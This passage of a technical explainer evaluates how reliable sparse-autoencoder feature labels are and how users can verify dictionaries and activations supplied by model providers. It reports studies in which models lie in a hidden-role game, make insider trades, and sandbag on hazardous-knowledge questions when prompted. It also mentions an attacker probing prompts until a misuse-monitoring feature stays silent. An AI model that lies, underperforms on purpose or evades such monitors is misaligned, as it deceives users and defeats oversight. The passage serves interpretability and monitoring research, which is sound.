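| Text collection | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.03, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.57, 0.44 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.86, 0.93 |

Van der Ben and colleagues call detection the most stable test and fuzzing the least, although fuzzing was more stable when only the sample of examples changed. With detection and simulation, the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Choosing features by their scores is therefore close to choosing at random unless the scores are averaged over many samples.

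The average score over a whole dictionary varies much less between runs than the score for a single feature, because the errors on individual features partly cancel. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the label test from SAEBench, a standard set of dictionary tests, five times on one Gemma Scope dictionary. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. A consistent score can still be wrong. Chanin checked other tests against artificial dictionaries whose true features were known, but the label test can't be checked this way because those dictionaries have no text to label. Korznikov and colleagues, cited by Chanin, found that dictionaries with random features matched trained ones on automated labelling.

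Chanin advises against two other SAEBench tests, TPP and SCR. TPP scores can fall as a dictionary trains, and SCR ranked a perfect artificial dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. The most reliable test was sae-probes, which measures how well a few features classify texts from 113 datasets. For someone choosing a dictionary to detect something, sae-probes is also closer to the task than a label score is.

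Human checks suggest that many labels are poor. The experts in Kim and colleagues' study classed 45% to 51% of the features as well explained and 43% to 46% as firing on texts with no coherent pattern. These shares are rough, because each expert fully classified only 85 to 106 features by hand and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest. The tool's default score cutoff also divides the features roughly in half, but a comparison on 233 features that the experts had inspected is more informative. In that comparison, a rule based only on scores classed 58% of the features with no coherent pattern as well explained.

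### Deception labels in a game that rewards lying

DeLeeuw and colleagues tested whether features labelled for deception respond when a model lies. Their game, based on the board game Secret Hitler, gives the model an invented record of five rounds in which it is the secret leader of the Fascist team. In the sixth round, other players ask it directly whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and the prompt tells the model that winning is its only concern. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

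The researchers searched Gemma Scope's labels for words such as "deception" and "dishonesty", then checked the features during the lies:

| Feature | Label | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | deception and betrayal | silent in most examples |
| 1741 | falsehoods in political speech | silent in most examples |
| 6442 | deception and manipulation | silent in most examples |
| 10248 | misinformation in news contexts | silent in most examples |
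| 5665 | secrecy in interactions | fired reliably |

They also steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 of Goodfire's features, using a version of the game with snails and slugs instead of political parties. The model kept lying whether they turned the feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" all the way down or all the way up, but turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

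There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but the text became badly incoherent. Turning up the feature labeled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions, although that label has no obvious connection to honesty. Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise hadn't.

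The evidence is limited. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, and the feature tests used variants of a single game plus some insider-trading transcripts from earlier research. GPT-4 told the lies in those transcripts, so they show how Gemma's features respond to another model's lies rather than its own. The steering tests used strengths at the ends of the scale, where Goodfire's own pirate example had already produced many factual errors. DeLeeuw and colleagues note that Goodfire may have served a quantized model.

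The deception features may have stayed silent simply because their labels describe deception as a topic. There is no reason to expect a feature that fires on stories of betrayal to fire on "I am a Snail", which is a lie only because the model was given a different role earlier. This would also explain the secrecy feature, since the game is full of secret roles. Alternatively, the dictionary may have no feature for lying.

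The rules in the game's prompt mention deception and lying, so they can be used to test the topic explanation. If the labels describe the topic, the features should fire on the rules but not on the reply. An honest reply to the same question would be a useful control, since a feature that fires equally on both replies isn't detecting the lie.

### Unlabelled features and insider trading

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave 149 prompts that invited insider trading to a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 70B. They sorted the responses into those that made the trade, those that found the trade but didn't make it, and refusals. When they plotted the feature values without using any labels, the trades and refusals formed separate clusters.

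The features that differed most between the two groups had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns". These labels describe the subject of the text, which the prompts' wording could easily affect. The 8B model's features also separated the groups, even though the responses that defined the groups appear to have come from the 70B model. If so, the text alone was probably enough to tell the groups apart. The result also needs to be tested on new prompts, since it is based on only 149.

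*43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, the independent study of the deceptive Llama model, had a similar problem. Judging from the texts that activated them most strongly, one feature linked to concealment seemed to respond to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model" and another to praise for the question. Such features can separate two sets of replies without representing concealment.

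### Two more steering studies with Goodfire's labels

Another experiment tested sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. The researchers used system prompts to make Llama 3.3 70B either try or sandbag on 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. It scored 58.6% when trying and 15.6% when sandbagging. They then steered the sandbagging model with each of 15 Goodfire features and measured recovery, the share of the 43-point gap that the feature closed. A steered score of 37.1%, for example, would be a 50% recovery.

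Some features with labels about sandbagging or being evaluated recovered hidden abilities better than unrelated features did, and about as well as features for expertise and truthfulness. But a feature for Japanese emoticons also helped, and one labelled "Expressing or achieving the best/optimal performance" had no significant effect. Earlier work had restored hidden abilities by adding random noise to a model, so some of these features may have helped only by disturbing it. Comparing them with random directions of the same size would test this. The recovery measure also ignored gibberish answers, which can make a damaging intervention look better than it is. Telling the model that it was deployed, not being evaluated, also worked.

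Berg and colleagues found a much larger effect. They suppressed or amplified random groups of two to four deception and roleplay features while Llama 3.3 70B followed a prompt to focus on its own focusing. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of 50 trials with the features suppressed and in 16% of 50 trials with them amplified. Under three control prompts, it never made the claim, whether the features were suppressed or amplified. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it scored 0.44 with suppression and 0.20 with amplification. Berg and colleagues conclude that the features may track honesty in general.

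One of their features was "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", the same one that failed to stop the lies in the snail game. It clearly changes what the model writes, but its effect on claims of consciousness doesn't show that it controls lying. Strong amplification can also damage a model's accuracy without making it less honest, which could explain the TruthfulQA gap. Comparing both scores with those of the unsteered model, and with those produced by steering random features at the same strength, would help separate these explanations.

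### Near misses

Random negative examples are too easy a test of a label, because they rarely resemble the concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used harder ones. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they picked the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into texts with no reasoning, and 45% to 90% of the features fired.

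For the features that passed, a language model wrote non-reasoning texts that activated them and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. No feature passed every test. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because reasoning can take many forms, while a cue such as "wait" keeps recurring, so a dictionary that has to use few features tends to keep the cue and lose the rest. Lying has no fixed wording either, so features for lying may have the same weakness.

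For a behavior such as lying, the test texts should vary the topic and the act separately:

| | The model lies | The model is honest |
|---|---|---|
| The text discusses deception | denies its secret role in a game about lying | summarizes a novel about a con artist |
| The text doesn't mention deception | tells a customer that a sold-out lamp is in stock | tells a customer that an available lamp is in stock |

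A feature for the act should fire on the examples in the left column, and a feature for the topic should fire on those in the top row. The novel and the sold-out lamp are the near misses that distinguish the two features.

### A procedure for testing a label

1. Read the feature's examples before its label. One of Kim and colleagues' experts read the machine-written descriptions first and later had to reverse three judgments. The two who started with the examples didn't have this problem. Judging a feature took the experts about a minute.
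2. Write positive and negative examples, including near misses and paraphrases. For a behavior, use the model's own replies, and make sure that the model knew the truth when it gave a false answer.
3. Choose a cutoff on one set of texts and measure recall and false alarms on another. Recall is the share of positive texts on which the feature exceeds the cutoff, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for negative texts. With 50 positives, an observed recall of 80% means that the true figure is probably between 67% and 89%.
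4. Inspect weak firings. Kim and colleagues divided each feature's examples into four groups by strength and took five from each. If the weakest group doesn't fit the label, raise the cutoff and measure recall again.
5. Rewrite the label to match the results, then test it on new texts. "Stories about betrayal" may be less exciting than "deception", but it is more useful if it's accurate. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system that automates this cycle of proposing, testing and refining a label.

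The test texts should be about as long as the real ones. A feature that fires wrongly on one token in 10,000 gives a false alarm on about 1% of 100-token texts, but on nearly 10% of 1,000-token texts.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a feature passes these tests with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Its balanced accuracy is 0.895, higher than the language models achieved in the fuzzing runs. If 0.1% of texts contain the behavior, 100,000 texts include 100 real cases, and the feature catches 80. It also fires on 1% of the other 99,900 texts, which adds 999 false alarms, so only 80 of its 1,079 alarms, or about 7%, are correct.

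The same feature does much better when the behavior is common:

| Share of texts with the behavior | Real cases caught per 100,000 texts | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | 900 | 90% |
| 1% | 800 | 990 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 999 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

This problem doesn't show up in a test set where half the texts contain the behavior. If only 0.1% of texts contain it, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half of the alarms to be correct. Confirming a rate that low requires testing roughly 3,750 negative texts without a false alarm.

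The feature can still be useful as a first filter. Reading the 1,079 texts it flags is far less work than reading all 100,000, and those texts include 80 of the 100 cases. But a user shouldn't treat a flag as evidence against a particular reply without a second check.

### When unlabelled features are enough

A user who already has examples of both groups of text they want to tell apart can train a classifier on the feature values without knowing what any feature means. The classifier can learn differences in style or topic instead of the intended one, just as easily as a misread label can hide that a feature responds to style or topic. It therefore needs testing on new texts, preferably on new subjects and with different wording.

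A feature also needs to beat a simple classifier trained on the raw activations, or there is little reason to use a sparse autoencoder. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, such a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.887, against 0.814 for the best single feature, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The paper concludes that the feature's advantage is that people can interpret it, but that advantage depends on having a tested label.

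Interventions can work without labels too. One experiment on Llama 3.3 70B found 26 features linked to self-correction by comparing matched prompt-reply pairs with shuffled pairs. Setting these features to zero made the model 25% less likely to start an answer over, while zeroing random features had no such effect.

Labels are hard to avoid when the user has no examples, for instance when searching a model for problems nobody has seen yet. Searching the labels for "deception" gives a list of candidate features to test. If a feature on that list does not activate, that is no evidence that the model is honest.

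## What remains unverified when the provider supplies the dictionary

If a setup passes every test in the earlier sections, the dictionary fits the activations it receives. The user still has to trust the provider about how it chose the dictionary, which features are missing, whether the model has changed, and whether the activations come from the model that customers use.

### One dictionary among many

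Dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured the overlap by pairing each feature in one dictionary with a single feature in another, choosing the pairs that maximized average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder row and matching by decoder column gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

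The 30% overlap for Llama 3 8B was between dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on one of its MLPs. The overlap was 42% for dictionaries of about 33,000 features trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M. Training more dictionaries slowly reduced the share of unmatched features. With nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

Many unmatched features are still interpretable. One Pythia feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to short groups of characters inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of 0.10. Someone who received only the second dictionary might never learn that a dictionary could include the first feature.

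A provider could also train several dictionaries and publish the one it likes best. If a feature appears in 95% of training runs, ten runs have a 40% chance of producing at least one dictionary without it. A user couldn't tell from the published weights why the provider chose them.

### What recurs between training runs

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 features, on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

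The 75% figure probably doesn't carry over to large models. GPT-2 is far smaller than Llama 3 8B, and its dictionaries had an eighth as many features. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries share a smaller proportion of their features, so 30% is the safer guess for a large dictionary on a large model.

The choice of activation function also matters. These are some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2:

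| Activation function | L0 | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

More training reduced the unstable share in the TopK dictionaries only to about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

Unstable features mattered less on average. They fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and their labels more often described fragments of words. Zeroing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than zeroing four times as many unstable ones.

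This does not necessarily contradict Delisle and Tan's finding that the most important features in several models rarely recur, because that finding involves only about 1% of features, while Gerasimov and colleagues removed random features from each group. Over whole dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found that more important features were slightly more likely to recur, with rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.19.

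Groups of features from two dictionaries can cover the same region of activation space even when no individual feature appears in both. Suppose one dictionary has three features in a plane, pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another has three pointing at 60°, 180° and 300°. The closest pairs are 60° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no feature counts as shared. Yet both dictionaries can reconstruct any vector in the plane. For a unit vector at 60°, the first uses two features with a value of 1 each, while the second uses one.

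Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions covered by one run's unstable features also described the unstable features from other runs well.

This only partly reassures someone interested in a single concept. By the paper's measure, the unstable features' region has an effective dimension of 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 coordinates, or roughly 450 to 500. The recurrence of such a large region doesn't show which directions in it have a meaning. Some unstable features may have other causes, according to the paper.

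A provider can train a few extra dictionaries and publish how often each feature reappears across them. These rates add information that label scores lack. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the labels could still score well, but the share of stable features fell sharply. A provider could also build a dictionary from the features that recur most often. In GPT-2, after brief further training, such a dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

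### Removed and missing features

A feature can be missing because the provider removed it, as Goodfire did with some of its features, or because training never produced it. Either way, the reconstruction should be worse on text that involves the feature's concept, but the overall fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) may barely change.

Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 and the average squared error is 25, so the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.25. The provider deletes a feature that fires at 5 on one token in 1,000 and whose decoder column has length 1. If that column is perpendicular to the existing error, the squared error on those tokens rises from 25 to 50. The average over all tokens rises only to 25.025, which gives an FVU of 0.25025. To notice the loss, the user has to compare the error on texts about the feature's concept with the error on similar texts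 about something else.

A deleted feature is harder to detect in a TopK dictionary. If the provider sets the feature's encoder row and bias to zero, the next-largest feature takes its place. L0 stays at K, and the replacement may offset part of the reconstruction error that the deletion causes.

Probes, which are simple classifiers, give a more direct test. The user collects texts with and without the concept and trains one probe on the activations x, a second on the reconstructions x̂, and a third on the errors x − x̂. If the first probe works on new texts but the second doesn't, the dictionary has probably lost the concept. If the third probe also works on new texts, that confirms that the information is in the error.

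Finding a concept in the dictionary's errors doesn't prove that the dictionary lacks it. Earlier research cited by Delisle and Tan found that much of a dictionary's error is linearly predictable from the activations, so the error can carry information about concepts that the dictionary also represents. Running the same test on a few harmless concepts gives a baseline. The test can't distinguish a deleted feature from one that the dictionary never learned, and it can't be run on a hosted service that returns only feature values.

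If no feature in the dictionary activates for a concept, that is weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept, even if the provider removed nothing. In Delisle and Tan's example, the dictionary explained 99.96% of the variance, yet a third of the remaining content was missing. A narrow feature can also replace a broad one, as with the "sta" feature that did not activate on "state".

Before concluding from inactive features that the model does not represent a concept in a text, the user needs other texts where the model is known to represent it, for example because a probe detects it there. If no feature responds to those texts, the user can conclude nothing from a lack of response elsewhere. If a feature does respond, the strength of the evidence from its inactivity on other texts depends on its recall.

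These gaps matter most for claims about everything a model might do. Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features and use the list to check, for example, that the model will never lie. Their results suggest treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a complete list of features.

### Models that change under the same name

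A provider can replace a model without changing its name in the API. The dictionary then receives activations from a model it wasn't made for. The effect could range from a slight loss of quality to complete failure, as with the move from base to chat models.

The user can check for this by saving the token IDs and activations of a few test texts and sending the same tokens again every week or month. In the tests described earlier, activations from repeated requests differed by about 1% in bf16. A much larger difference means something has changed, possibly the weights, the precision or the serving software, and only the provider can tell the user which.

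If the service may return saved results, as Neuronpedia can, adding a few new tokens to the end of the test text makes it a new request. Later tokens can't affect earlier activations, so the activations for the original text should still match.

A small update might change the model's behavior on one subject and hardly change it on others, so some of the test texts should come from the user's own application.

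Published hashes, a type of checksum, also help. A user can check a downloaded dictionary against its hash, but can't do the same for a model on the provider's servers. The model's hash is a claim that an auditor with access to the weights could check later. The hashes are most useful if the provider lists each dictionary's hash beside the hash of the model version used to train it, and announces every change.

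### Whether the activations come from the model that serves customers

A provider may have an innocent reason to compute activations on a separate copy of the model, such as production software that doesn't support extracting them. But the copy could be older or more heavily quantized than the model that answers customers.

At the last layer, the user can check for this. A language model normally turns the last block's output h into token probabilities p with the final norm and an output matrix W_U, which has one row per token in the vocabulary:

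p = softmax(W_U Norm(h))

In the earlier transcoder example, RMSNorm turned the activation (3, 4) into about (0.85, 1.13). If a vocabulary has three tokens with output rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), their scores are 0.85, 1.13 and 1.98. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of about 18%, 24% and 57%. The user can send the same token IDs to the ordinary API and check whether it returns those probabilities, apart from rounding.

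This test requires the output matrix, the final norm's weights and any later adjustment, such as a cap on the scores. It works best at positions where several next tokens are plausible, because two different models may both assign an obvious next token a probability close to 100%.

If the output matrix is secret, a user with enough data can still check whether the activations and probabilities fit together. Write w_i and w_j for the rows of two tokens. If the model doesn't cap its scores, then

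log p_i − log p_j = (w_i − w_j) · Norm(h)

The unknown difference w_i − w_j is a vector with as many coordinates as the activation. The user can estimate it by linear regression from many positions, then test the estimate on new ones. The regression can absorb the norm's learned weights, so the user only has to divide each activation by its root mean square. For an activation with 4,096 coordinates, the regression needs more than 4,096 positions at which the API returns both probabilities. Many APIs return only the most likely tokens, so the data may be hard to collect. The estimate also reveals a small part of the model's weights, which gives the provider a reason to refuse.

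Neither version of the check works for middle layers. A provider could return the correct last-layer activations with layer-12 activations from another model. To connect layer 12 with the probabilities, the user would have to run all the blocks in between, which requires their weights. A correlation between the two layers' activations isn't enough, because two different models given the same text can also have correlated activations.

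The last-layer check is also better at catching mistakes than at catching deception, because a provider that knows the probabilities and the output matrix can construct a vector that fits them. *DiFR*, the method described earlier for comparing activation summaries, can test other layers, but only against a trusted reference run. For a closed model, someone with access to the weights has to produce that run.

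### Cryptographic proofs

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way to verify a response without revealing the weights. With the FlashProve system, a provider commits to a particular model, then proves that each response came from it. The system uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that a calculation was done correctly, which others can check without seeing the secret inputs. Anthropic gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money.

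FlashProve is an open-source prototype for proving inference in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Its overhead is 70 to 95 times normal inference, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Proving every response would therefore take a lot of computation, but spot checks might be practical. If a provider proved one request in 1,000, the average overhead would be roughly 7–10% of normal inference. If it had used the wrong model for 1% of requests, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one case. This works only if the provider doesn't know in advance which requests it will have to prove.

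Anthropic presents these as proofs about responses. An activation is an intermediate result of the same calculation, so a similar proof could in principle establish where it came from. The user would still have to trust the provider's choice of dictionary and its account of any removed features.

### Why providers withhold information

Providers have legitimate reasons not to release everything. In its October 2026 statement on evaluators, Anthropic says some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

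With an open-weight model or a steering service, someone could use a dictionary feature to strengthen harmful behavior. Read-only access is safer because the user can't change the activations. But if the provider also uses the feature to monitor for misuse, an attacker with read access could try different prompts until the feature doesn't activate.

The details needed to attach a dictionary can reveal trade secrets, because the hook site and the number of coordinates describe the model's architecture. Large numbers of activations could also make the model easier to copy.

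These reasons don't justify concealing that features were removed. A provider can withhold every dangerous feature and still publish the number of removed features, their broad categories, and the FVU before and after their removal.

### How the remedies compare

Each remedy covers only some of the gaps:

| Remedy | Choice of dictionary | Missing features | Changed model | Source of the activations |
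|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the dictionary and model | no help | no help | helps if the provider reports every change | helps only if an auditor checks the model |
| Unfiltered dictionary for vetted researchers | no help | reveals removed features, but not ones never learned | no help | no help |
| Second dictionary from another party | helps | helps, but both may miss the same feature | no help | no help |
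| Probes on the same activations | avoids the problem for concepts with examples | can detect a loss for those concepts | a drop in accuracy may be a warning | no help |
| Outside staff within the company | helps if they can see the unpublished dictionaries | helps if they can see the unfiltered version | helps if they can see the update records | helps if they can inspect the production system |

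Probes require the fewest resources for a user who already has a concept in mind and can collect labelled examples. They don't depend on the provider's dictionary, but they can't reveal a concept nobody thought to look for.

A second dictionary is better suited to open-ended searches, but training one requires a lot of data. The smallest training run mentioned earlier used 110 million tokens. If each activation has 4,096 coordinates stored at 16 bits, the activations for that many tokens take up about 0.9 TB at one hook site. With a closed model, the provider has to agree to hand them over or let the other party train the dictionary on its servers.

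The second dictionary should also be independent of the first. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every Gemma Scope dictionary started from the same random seed, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between independently trained ones. If one independent dictionary lacks a feature that another has, the user can check whether a group of features in the first predicts that feature's value in the second. If it does, the dictionaries may divide the same region differently.

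### Outside staff within the company

Outside staff could examine all four gaps, but only if their access extends to the relevant systems. In October 2026, Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR's team and said METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Сизов (2026) quotes more of the terms in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. The team has access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in a few categories, including information about model architectures, so a report might have to leave out the hook site. METR can publicly state whether it considers a redaction justified.

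In its November 2026 statement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI offers assessors access based on what each evaluation needs. They receive some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems. Goodfire's analysis of model internals is the closest to checking a dictionary for outside users, but its main purpose is to monitor and debug training runs. Its primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings.

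The other assessors' access can be narrow. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and states that this isn't comparable to employee-level access. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six has four months of access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the program falls far short of what OpenAI promised.

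Users also depend on what the assessors can publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters report that both companies sought significant control over this because they worried about trade secrets. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get written approval before publishing. Transluce's 2026 terms are looser. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can disclose whether these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

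Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A useful report on a supplied dictionary would name the model version the evaluators inspected, state whether they compared the returned activations with those of the production model, and give the number of features the provider had removed. It could do this without publishing the features or the weights.
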